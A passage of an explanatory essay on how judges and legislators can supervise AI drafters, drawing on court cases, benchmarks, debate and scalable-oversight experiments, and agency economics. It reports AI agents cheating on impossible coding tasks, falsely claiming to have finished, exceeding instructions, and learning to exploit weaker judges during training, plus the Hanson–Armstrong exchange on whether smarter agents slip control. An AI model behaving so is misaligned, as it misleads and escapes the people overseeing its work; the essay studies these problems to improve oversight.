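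The best evidence against a sweeping version of this argument comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong.

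The hotline staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. Participants in the co-writing experiments had only their own opinions for comparison, and a judge who reads the memo but not the docket has even less. Green's pessimism therefore seems right for a principal whose only information comes from the drafter, but too strong for one who has other evidence and uses it.

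### The bill summary test

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, has run the largest of these trials in which officials were the reviewers. The 12 analysts who write the bill summaries it publishes cannot keep up, and thousands of bills have no summary or get one late, so CRS tried AI. Its director, Karen Donfried, described the results to the House Administration Committee on 25 June 2026.

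CRS used six AI products to summarize about 1,000 bills, and its staff reviewed the 3,000 summaries, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*. They judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that less than 3 percent were good enough.

A reader can spot an incoherent summary without opening anything else. To judge a summary's accuracy, the reader needs both the bill and the existing law, because CRS summaries have to explain how a bill would change the law. To judge its relevance, the reader needs a sense of what it should have included. The 3 percent figure doesn't show which kind of fault was most common, because it isn't broken down by the four standards. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the analysts' own first drafts would pass.

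The result is poor evidence about today's systems, though several committee members took it as confirmation that AI is unreliable. CRS ran the tests in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September, according to Donfried's written testimony, and it used free versions of the products. The models have improved greatly since. Legis1 reports that CRS plans to spend 12 months in fiscal 2027 comparing five current tools, including ChatGPT and Claude.

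In the meantime, CRS hopes to give AI a narrower task. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried said AI could identify which bills are heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarize those first. A mistake would be fairly easy to notice, since a bill would reach the floor without a summary.

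The test is better evidence about reviewers. CRS staff rejected at least 97 percent of the machine-written summaries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve AI text without scrutiny. But the conditions were very favourable. CRS employs people who write such summaries for a living, and the reviewers had set standards and could read each bill in full. They could also reject a summary without consequence, because no member of Congress was waiting for it. An analyst with a backlog and a vote the next morning might be more lenient. The test also does not show whether the summaries that passed contained faults the reviewers missed.

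### What more reading time would catch

A principal who spent more time reading the draft would catch contradictions, stray text and undefined terms, and one who also opened the sources would catch invented cases and reversed outcomes. Judge Julien Neals's staff could have found the three reversed outcomes in his opinion in perhaps an hour, and Matthew Reeves could have found his five false citations in minutes.

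Extra time probably does less to reduce slant. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who finished their posts in less than 160 seconds moved 0.38 towards the assistant's side, while those who took four to six minutes moved 0.20. The assistant still moved the slower writers noticeably, even though they took longer than five sentences require. Participants also chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have cared more about the subject and been harder to sway. Clerks still seem to persuade Supreme Court justices even in the most important cases, which the justices study closely.

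A reviewer can find an objection that the drafter missed by reading the underlying material, if there is little enough of it, but not by rereading the draft. An analyst can read a whole bill, and a judge who sets aside a few days can read most trial records. At one minute per comment, the 88,800 comments in the environmental docket would take 1,480 hours to read, or 37 working weeks. The reviewer might need only ten minutes to read the agent's list of searches and see that each one had stopped at ten results. She would still have to order wider searches to learn what the agent had left out.

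## What changes when the drafter is more capable than the principal?

A judge who doubts her clerk's memo can test it against decades of legal experience, while the clerk has usually just left law school. The comparison between AI drafters and clerks is weakest here, because a strong AI system may draw on more knowledge of both the case and the law than its principal has.

### Principals who know less than their drafters

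Some human principals already supervise drafters who are more capable than they are. A transport minister can't check her engineers' calculations, and few members of Congress could write a tax statute. For *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting*, Oei and Osofsky (2019) interviewed government lawyers who had worked on tax bills over four decades. They found that experts controlled the drafting and wrote for other experts, so members of Congress vote on texts that were not written for them. Most of the lawyers did not consider readability important as long as the substance was right.

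Federal agencies also draft for Congress. Walker's *Legislating in the Shadows* (2017) describes the confidential "technical drafting assistance" that agencies give congressional staff. An agency specialist can warn the staff that a bill would needlessly disrupt existing law, but the agency also gets an early and hidden say in the wording. *The Origins of Legislation* (2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem that begins before Congress enacts a law.

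Principals who are less capable than their drafters rely mostly on other people for protection. Government drafters have professional duties, and The Loophole (2016), a journal about legislative drafting, says these are just as complex as those of lawyers in private practice. An official who misleads a minister also risks a career that might last another 20 years. Rival experts protect principals too. A minister who can't follow a calculation can still notice that two engineers disagree about it, and members of Congress who oppose a tax bill can find their own tax lawyers.

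All of this requires drafters with something to lose and rivals who know as much as the drafters do, but it doesn't require the principal to understand the text.

### How big is the gap in legal work?

The best direct comparison of AI systems with legal experts is a blinded study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen US contract law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind students ask, then judged 2,918 pairs of answers. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors preferred the AI answers to one another's about three times in four. They flagged 12.06 percent of one another's answers as harmful, more than three times the rate for the AI answers.

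Features such as length, structure and confidence of tone explained only part of the AI systems' advantage, according to a blog post, *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*. The researchers measured these features to check whether the professors were rewarding polish.

The AI systems did about as well as the best professor and better than the typical one. The questions were short, and the study did not test research or long drafts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and is no longer close to the best model, and most principals know much less about contract law than a contracts professor.

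AI systems may have a larger advantage in searching. Ho and Martin note that a team of government lawyers spent two years trying to count the federal crimes in the US Code and concluded that they could produce only a rough guess. STARA, the Stanford system that rebuilt most of Justice Stephen Breyer's appendix and found offices he had missed, has also searched for federal crimes. The project's own page, *What Is the Law?*, compares STARA with other AI tools.

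| Tool | Share of its entries that were correct | Share of the relevant provisions it found |
|---|---|---|
| STARA | 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 89% | 14.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Survey | 41.5% | 7.2% |

A spot check of the provisions on Gemini's list would be reassuring, even though the list left out six out of seven provisions. According to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the general-purpose tools seemed unable to work through hundreds or thousands of sources, and sometimes ignored explicit limits on what to search. RegLab had an interest in the result because it built STARA. The other products have probably improved since.

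Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, gave STARA a harder test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The answer key came from a survey that teams of federal attorneys spend more than six months compiling each year. STARA agreed with the attorneys 83 percent of the time, but when the researchers checked the disagreements, they found that the attorneys had often missed something. For example, the attorneys had listed ten states with programmes or laws that let people start a business while drawing unemployment benefits. STARA found nine of those and five others. After such corrections, STARA's accuracy was 92 percent.

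That figure is slightly too high. The researchers corrected only the answers on which STARA and the attorneys disagreed, so a mistake that both made still counted as correct. Some of the researchers had also helped develop STARA.

A layperson would struggle to spot STARA's remaining errors. It sometimes confused related legal concepts or misread an exception to a rule. It can also miss a provision when a keyword filter, used to save computing costs, removes the text before the language model reads it. The commercial tools did much worse on the same questions. Lexis+ AI scored 64 percent and Westlaw's tool scored 58 percent, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50 percent.

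The capability gap therefore depends heavily on the tool and the task. A judge who has read that AI beats law professors may well trust a product that is barely better than a coin toss. Even a strong model is uneven. When Ho and Martin gave one such model a false description of a precedent, it accepted the description. Yet in its first answer to another question, the same model made arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him. A human lawyer who is brilliant on one point is fairly likely to be competent on the next, and principals will be tempted to judge AI drafters in the same way.

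### Not just a cleverer clerk

Matthew Reeves had to show the Alabama ruling on false citations to his clients and to the judges in his other cases. An AI drafter can't face a comparable penalty because it has no licence or career to lose, though a court can punish the lawyer who signed and customers can leave the developer.

Copies of one system also share its faults, and switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

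To see why this matters, suppose that two AI checkers each miss 10 percent of the mistakes in a draft, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses:

share of mistakes that both miss = 0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9

If the two checkers' misses are independent, *r* is 0 and 1 percent of mistakes get past both. If *r* is 0.5, 5.5 percent do. The second checker then catches fewer than half of the mistakes that the first missed, although it catches 90 percent of all mistakes.

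An AI agent may also draft faster than a judge can check its work. At 18 minutes each, it could write 26 memos like the one on the environmental docket in an eight-hour day, but the judge could check only four in that time if each takes two hours to check properly.

AI drafters may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this about AI systems that do safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, but much of their argument applies to drafting. Developers train models partly on human approval, which tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave those they don't. Some of the remaining mistakes will also be strange. A research agent might put "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which tips off the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to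 look for it.

They also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 percent of samples. A lawyer who asks an AI for a precedent that doesn't exist is setting it a similar task.

A developer can also slant its system's drafts without meaning to. Ho and Martin explain that ChatGPT overused the word "delve" because much of the feedback used to train it came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common. That is harmless in an email but less so when a judge asks a model what a word in a statute ordinarily means. Ho and Martin also worry that a vendor could treat judges differently from other customers, and recall that Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with nonexistent cars. They cite no AI company that has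 done this to a court.

It is also hard to tell from an AI system's record what it is trying to do. Butler Snow could learn something about Reeves by checking 330 old filings. An AI drafter has a far longer record, but most of it may belong to earlier versions, and good behaviour on routine work may not continue when a task is impossible or an instruction gets in the way of finishing it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had sometimes exceeded their instructions. Economists call this kind of hidden information adverse selection, and Rauba and colleagues compare it to buying a used car, where a seller with a good car can prove its quality by offering a warranty.

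Some of the differences favour the principal. An AI agent can leave a complete log of its searches and the documents it opened, whereas a clerk may not remember which cases she skimmed and dropped. A principal can also have the system draft again from the same materials, leaving out both her own tentative view and the system's first answer. As a clerk, Richard Posner once wrote a draft for the losing side by mistake. A judge can now request such a draft deliberately, and she needs only the time to read it. She can also test the system on hundreds of questions with known answers before she relies on it, which a clerk would not tolerate.

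### Are smarter agents harder to control?

An older argument about AI bears on whether a smarter drafter is worse for the person who signs. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints, while people gradually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario does not fit what economists know about agents who fail their principals.

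In economics, agency rents are the gains an agent makes from knowing or doing things that the principal can't see. Hanson expected these rents, and the principal's losses, to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose a drafter's work is worth 100 to a principal, and she loses 10 because he pursues his own aims. If a smarter drafter's work is worth 200 and she loses 20 in the same way, she keeps 180 instead of 90.

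Hanson's strongest point is that economic models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses. He suspected that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs someone to manage the kingdom would do better with a smarter manager. He thought that anyone who believes AI is a radically different case should have to show why.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, answered with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious betrayals, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions being able to restrain AI too.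 A reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the disasters. Nobody in the exchange had counted whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, which is the comparison that matters.

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature widely and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This weakens Hanson's strongest point, because a model in which both sides reason perfectly has no intelligence gap to study. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if she can't see what he does.

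Carlier and Davidson thought that the models' results depend too much on their assumptions to settle whether smarter agents are worse. Agency rents would probably rise if monitoring were harder and tasks more complex, while competition between AI systems, which are easy to copy, would lower them. Hanson replied that critics can say of any theory that its results depend too much on its assumptions. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists would have studied this unawareness more if it explained many real failures.

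For ordinary drafting, I think Hanson is probably right about the average text. A legislator with no staff will usually get a better bill from a strong model than from a weak one. But Hanson also lists hidden information and easy coordination between agents among the things that make agents harder to manage, and copies of one model can make the same mistake in a thousand offices without coordinating. Armstrong's point about institutions matters more for drafting than what he says about deposed kings. Opposing counsel wants to find a false citation in a brief, but there may be nobody looking for a bad definition in a bill.

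### Gaps in the instructions

A principal can also get a bad draft because she left something out of her instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions people give AI systems to contracts, which always have gaps. People cannot foresee every situation, writing terms for those they do foresee takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter.

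Their example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because doing so doesn't reduce the reward. A human mover whose contract also omits vases walks around it, because she understands that the contract includes an implied term against breaking things. She would also recognize when that term no longer applied, for example if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

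Today's language models are much better at this than that robot because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing. If a legislator asks for a tax credit for flood defences, a good model will probably add an effective date without being reminded. But it may also settle a question that a human drafter would have asked her about, such as whether the credit should reach people who owe no tax.

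The mover avoids the vase partly because she understands the implied term, but also because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that outside penalties would be difficult to apply to AI. They suggest building in something like a conscience, so that a system counts it as a loss when it predicts that people would judge an action wrong. An AI drafter would have to predict what people would condemn if they knew everything, since a system that avoided only what they were likely to notice would be no safer.

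They also borrow a warning from economics that if a principal strongly rewards the part of a job she can measure, the agent may neglect the rest. A law firm that judges AI drafters only by whether their citations exist may end up with one that cites real cases but misses the precedent that defeats the client's argument.

### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

Researchers test this by giving a weaker judge, human or AI, questions whose answers the researchers already know. In "consultancy", one strong model argues for an answer and the judge can usually question it, much as Judge Beverly Martin questioned her clerks. In "debate", which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two strong models argue for opposing answers.

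Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Some of the gain in the successful experiments probably came from putting evidence in front of the judge, not from better checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that when people had a single adviser, many of their mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

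A larger gap in capability makes supervision harder. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often supervision would succeed across a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with that advantage should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. The estimates allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7 percent in debate but only 10 percent in a game about backdoors in computer code. The code game is closer to a lobbyist's bill, where the problem may be one clause in a long text.

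Experiments in 2026 showed more precisely when a second opinion helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a coding or logic problem and defend its answer to a weaker judge. In some runs, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

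| Strong model | Judge | Problems the strong model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

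The critic helped most in the pairings with the most capable models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve only one problem in eight alone. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked less after hearing from the critic, and summarised its opinion as testimony. One short critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

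Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and errors in code are unusually easy to demonstrate, because a critic can name an input on which the program fails. But a critic of the flood-defence bill could similarly name a good product that the phrase "permanent engineered barriers" excludes, and the legislator could check the claim without being able to draft a statute.

Debate may help people more than it helps weaker AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's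 accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be chance.

These results are less bad for the single adviser than they look, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Its good and bad advice could therefore be expected to cancel out, whereas a real drafter is usually right. The gain from debate is more informative, but 57.6 percent is still not much better than guessing. The best human result, 65.3 percent, came from combining several judges' votes with different weights.

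A weaker judge can also do harm during training, if the stronger model learns to exploit what the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. The weaker model soon accepted more answers, but fewer of them were right. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, and accuracy held up much better afterwards. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because otherwise it learned to win by writing at length, whether or not the answer was wrong.

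Most principals have no critic and just read what one AI system has written. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure. The more useful of two kinds of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but made no clear difference when it was wrong. People who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more often than not. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that AI help has to make the system's errors easier to detect, perhaps by supplying evidence or tests for answers that people could not have produced themselves.

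Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in an experiment based on real court work, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, the other side can ask for a default judgment. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each such request in debt cases, checking more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that it should have refused 4 percent outright and reduced the amount in 10 percent. They then built an AI assistant that makes a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the lines in the file that support it. Law students who used it were 6 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those without it.

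The researchers consider the test conservative because the students had more time than court attorneys do, but an attorney with four minutes might accept a recommendation without reading the highlighted lines. The task was also easier to review than most drafting because it came with a fixed list of requirements and files of only about 55 pages.

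## Which control practices carry over to AI drafters?

The law students who reviewed default judgments had a list of requirements to check. Most principals have no such list for the drafts they sign, so they control their drafters in other ways, starting with whom they hire. These practices developed for human drafters, who have careers to protect and can answer questions about what they read. Some also work with AI drafters, but others are much less effective.

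### Choosing a like-minded drafter

Principals who can't check everything will want a drafter who makes the choices they would make themselves. Justice Anthony Kennedy at times had prominent conservative lawyers and judges screen his clerkship applicants. Bonica and colleagues suggest he may have worried about liberal clerks swaying his decisions. The practice assumes a drafter's views are fairly stable and that interviews and references reveal them.

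An AI drafter's tendencies are harder to learn, and they may not resemble an experienced judge's. *Judge AI* (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat two experiments in which professional judges and law students had decided a case from full briefs and a record. The model followed precedent more closely than the judges had and closely matched the students. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that other leading models also tended to disregard nonlegal factors. A judge who believes in applying rules strictly may welcome this, but one who thinks experience teaches when to bend a rule would get a drafter with a beginner's habits. Telling the model to write like her may not fix this, because Ho and Martin found AI "personas" of particular judges still imperfect.

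A better way to find out is to test the system on cases the judge has already decided. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Bloomberg Government that after writing a 130-page ruling the traditional way and releasing it, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact in the same case. He wanted to know how much time the tool would save, but a judge could use the same method to see where the tool's choices differ from hers. She would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. She should also keep checking for slant even if the system passes, since people rarely notice slant they agree with.

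### Deciding before reading the draft

Supreme Court justices vote before anyone drafts the opinion, and members of the House tax committee used to settle a policy before they saw its text. Deciding first requires nothing of the drafter, so it should work as well with an AI system as with a clerk.

The most direct evidence is *First Impressions* (2026), which found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they read the summary before the reviews. People who read the reviews first often did not change their opinion at all. Judges have more training and more at stake than shoppers, but the study supports forming a view from the original material before reading a summary.

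Deciding first is harder when the AI also selects the evidence. Three judges who use AI to help draft rulings told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that they don't rely on it to decide how to rule. One of them said he would begin a hypothetical age discrimination case by uploading everything and asking the system to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He would still make the decision, but he would base it partly on the evidence the AI selected. The AI might miss a remark that seems discriminatory only when read beside another document.

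Dominguez Braswell (2026), a judge, argues in *Invisible judgments* that every ruling depends on many small "micro-judgments" about framing and assumptions, and that badly used AI can hide them. A judge could not make all of these in advance, but she could take a few minutes to write down the result, her main reasons and the argument that worries her most, and then compare the draft with her notes.

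### Instructions and limits

Written rules can govern the people who use an AI system or the system itself. Rodriguez's rules govern his staff, who must clear any new AI tool with him, run AI work through the editing features in Microsoft Word, and check AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. These rules are more useful than a ban alone because they tell staff what to do with AI text, but they depend on staff admitting that they used AI.

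Some limits on the system don't depend on anyone's honesty. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the version of Copilot that the House bought won't criticise politicians or parties, so a staff member can't use it to write an attack on an opponent, though she can still use a different chatbot.

The largest test of instructions and training took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and the third got only the general course. JudgeGPT had hidden instructions to cite only cases that the system had supplied to it.

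Judges with the specific training each sent about 212 more requests than judges without the assistant, while those with only the general course sent about 25 more. The training shifted requests towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions whose answers are harder to verify. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, trained judges were more likely to decide cases themselves and use AI only to write up their reasons.

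Districts with a typical share of trained judges resolved about 6.3 percent more cases, and appeals per resolved case fell slightly. This is good evidence that the assistant did not cause a large increase in obviously bad rulings. It is weaker evidence about subtle faults, because people appeal only when they notice a fault and can afford to challenge it, and because the figures cover less than a year after the training.

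Principals can also give instructions partway through. Some judges comment on a clerk's outline before the clerk writes, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested an AI equivalent. Writers prompted to examine the assumptions in an AI system's plan were more likely to change their minds about whether its work was ready. The effect was small, and the measure counted changes in either direction, so the result shows more reconsideration but not necessarily better judgement.

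### Counter-clerks and rival drafts

Justice Antonin Scalia typically hired one liberal clerk to work alongside three conservatives. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Seinfeld describes being this "counter-clerk" in the Court's 2002 term, whose role was to keep Scalia "honest". Scalia was an originalist: he read the Constitution as the public would have understood it when it was enacted. Seinfeld's job was to object when Scalia strayed from that method, not to argue against it.

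In one case Scalia and Seinfeld agreed on the result but not on the reasons. They argued for hours over several days, but Seinfeld couldn't change Scalia's mind. He then spent a weekend writing a two-page memo on why Scalia's reasoning "wouldn't write". By Monday the chief justice had assigned the opinion to Scalia, who told Seinfeld, "Do it your way."

Seinfeld failed to persuade Scalia in two much more prominent cases, about race in admissions at the University of Michigan. He told Scalia that Congress had passed laws benefiting Black Americans as a group soon after the Civil War, and that an originalist had to explain those laws or vote for the university. Scalia voted against the university both times, and none of the opinions he wrote or joined in those cases contained any originalist argument.

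In *Two Cheers for Counterclerks*, Dorf (2016) argues that the arrangement made this kind of failure likely. Three conservative clerks could supply originalist arguments for the result Scalia already favoured, and the one liberal clerk was not supposed to point out that Scalia's method almost always led to results he liked. Dorf's criticism fits Seinfeld's two stories, but they are one clerk's recollections from one year. Bonica and colleagues found that clerks sway justices most in important cases, which suggests that other clerks sometimes succeeded where Seinfeld failed.

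An AI system can write a rival draft in minutes, and the principal can let it criticize her whole approach. She may prefer two pages, as Seinfeld wrote, because a second full draft would double her reading. In the experiments with AI critics, one short critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

It is harder to get an AI system to keep disagreeing with its principal. After failing for days to persuade Scalia with one argument, Seinfeld came back with a new one, whereas the model that Ho and Martin tested accepted a judge's false description of a precedent. A principal should therefore request a rival draft routinely, from a system that hasn't seen the main draft or her view. If she requests one only when she has doubts, she won't have one for the drafts that wrongly convince her.

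### A second reader

Judge Henry Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft before it reaches him. The formula for two AI checkers applies to any pair of readers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give its general form, in which the readers may miss different shares of faults, p₁ and p₂, and r is again the correlation between their misses:

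share that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two readers who each miss 20 percent of faults will together miss 4 percent if their errors are independent, and 12 percent if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

People's errors correlate when they share the same training, or when the second reader relaxes because the first has approved the draft. AI systems can make the same mistakes without seeing one another's verdicts. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation between errors for AI models judging product labels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured it for AI forecasts and gives typical figures for human forecasters. The table shows what the formula gives for such figures, assuming each reader misses 20 percent of errors.

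| Pair of readers | Source | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.6% to 8.8% |
| AI models from different families | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| AI models from different families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| AI models from the same family | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| AI models from the same family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 12.5% |
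| AI forecasters from different developers | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 16.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because forecast errors vary in size, while a reader either catches a fault or misses it. Gorbett and colleagues' figures also come from the models' internal activity, not their written answers. Still, choosing a checker from a different family lowers the rate of joint misses by only about two to three percentage points in the two studies that make this comparison.

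Adding more AI readers also soon stops helping. *SynthAVE* estimates that its 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine were equivalent to about two. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat every individual judge, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

Skill often matters more than independence. If the first reader misses 20 percent of faults, a weak second reader who independently misses half leaves 10 percent undetected. A strong second reader who misses only 10 percent leaves 8 percent, even if the correlation between the two readers' misses (r) is 0.5. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7 percent of the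 errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's skill rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a second AI reader also needs a written statement of what the principal wanted. Without one, it can only compare the draft with itself. The paper is about computer code, but its argument seems right for bills too, because no reader can tell from the text alone whether a member of Congress meant to leave out Washington, DC. But Song's reviewers did no better when they saw the original request, though a reader could recognise many of the planted errors without it.

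Gorbett and colleagues also offer an easy way to expose some shared errors. If a checker accepts both "the court dismissed the suit" and "the court let the suit proceed", anyone can tell without opening the case that it is wrong about one of them. In their tests on models' written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the same false claim.

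### Checking citations at the source

Opening every source a draft cites is a useful check on any drafter, because it tests the text regardless of who wrote it. The check matters more with AI drafters, which can invent convincing court cases, and software can now do part of it.

The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for default judgments first extracts quotations from the court file, then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. After this check, it writes its recommendation, with a link to the page. This prevents it from showing the reviewer an invented quotation, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one.

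Law students who used the assistant made 62 percent fewer errors about the amount of the debt and 47 percent fewer about the date of the last payment. These facts are hard to find in a file but easy to confirm. It seems to have helped less with "chain of title", where a reviewer must work out whether the debt passed properly from one owner to the next. Students caught half of those defects with or without it, although there were only six to catch.

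A tool's design affects whether people check its output. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30 percent without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to passages in the complaint itself, which they may skip if they have a summary.

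### Reading the working record

An AI agent's log can be more complete than a clerk's memory. Ho and Martin needed such a log to discover the ten-result limit behind the memo on environmental comments.

That limit is not unusual. For each question, JudgeGPT retrieves the ten highest-ranked passages from a collection of 129,235 documents. Its instruction to cite only those passages helps prevent invented cases, but an important precedent could rank eleventh, and a judge who reads only the answer wouldn't know it was missing.

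*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing their output, so they need to supervise agents while they work. This makes sense for an agent that can delete files or spend money. A draft usually does no harm until somebody issues it, so it is normally soon enough to read the log once the draft is finished.

The principal should read a record of what the AI drafter did rather than rely on its explanation of why, which may not match its reasoning. A list of the searches it ran and where each one stopped is harder to get wrong than such an explanation.

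Logs also show what people asked the system to do. In about a fifth of their requests, the Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT to assess a decision or draft reasoning on its own, according to The Decoder. A chief judge might want to know that, but judges have good reasons to keep their deliberations private. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company with a case in court should not be able to plan its strategy from the judge's old prompts. Courts that keep logs therefore need to control who can read them.

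### Random spot checks

Senator Elissa Slotkin's office lets staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work, but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. The office enforces this with unannounced spot checks. The policy is too new to tell how well the checks work.

Spot checks affect people partly by making them more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. Spot checks may make Slotkin's staff more careful, but there is no reason to expect them to do the same for the chatbot. They can, however, measure how often an AI drafter makes mistakes.

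If a share q of drafts is faulty, the chance that n random checks include at least one faulty draft is

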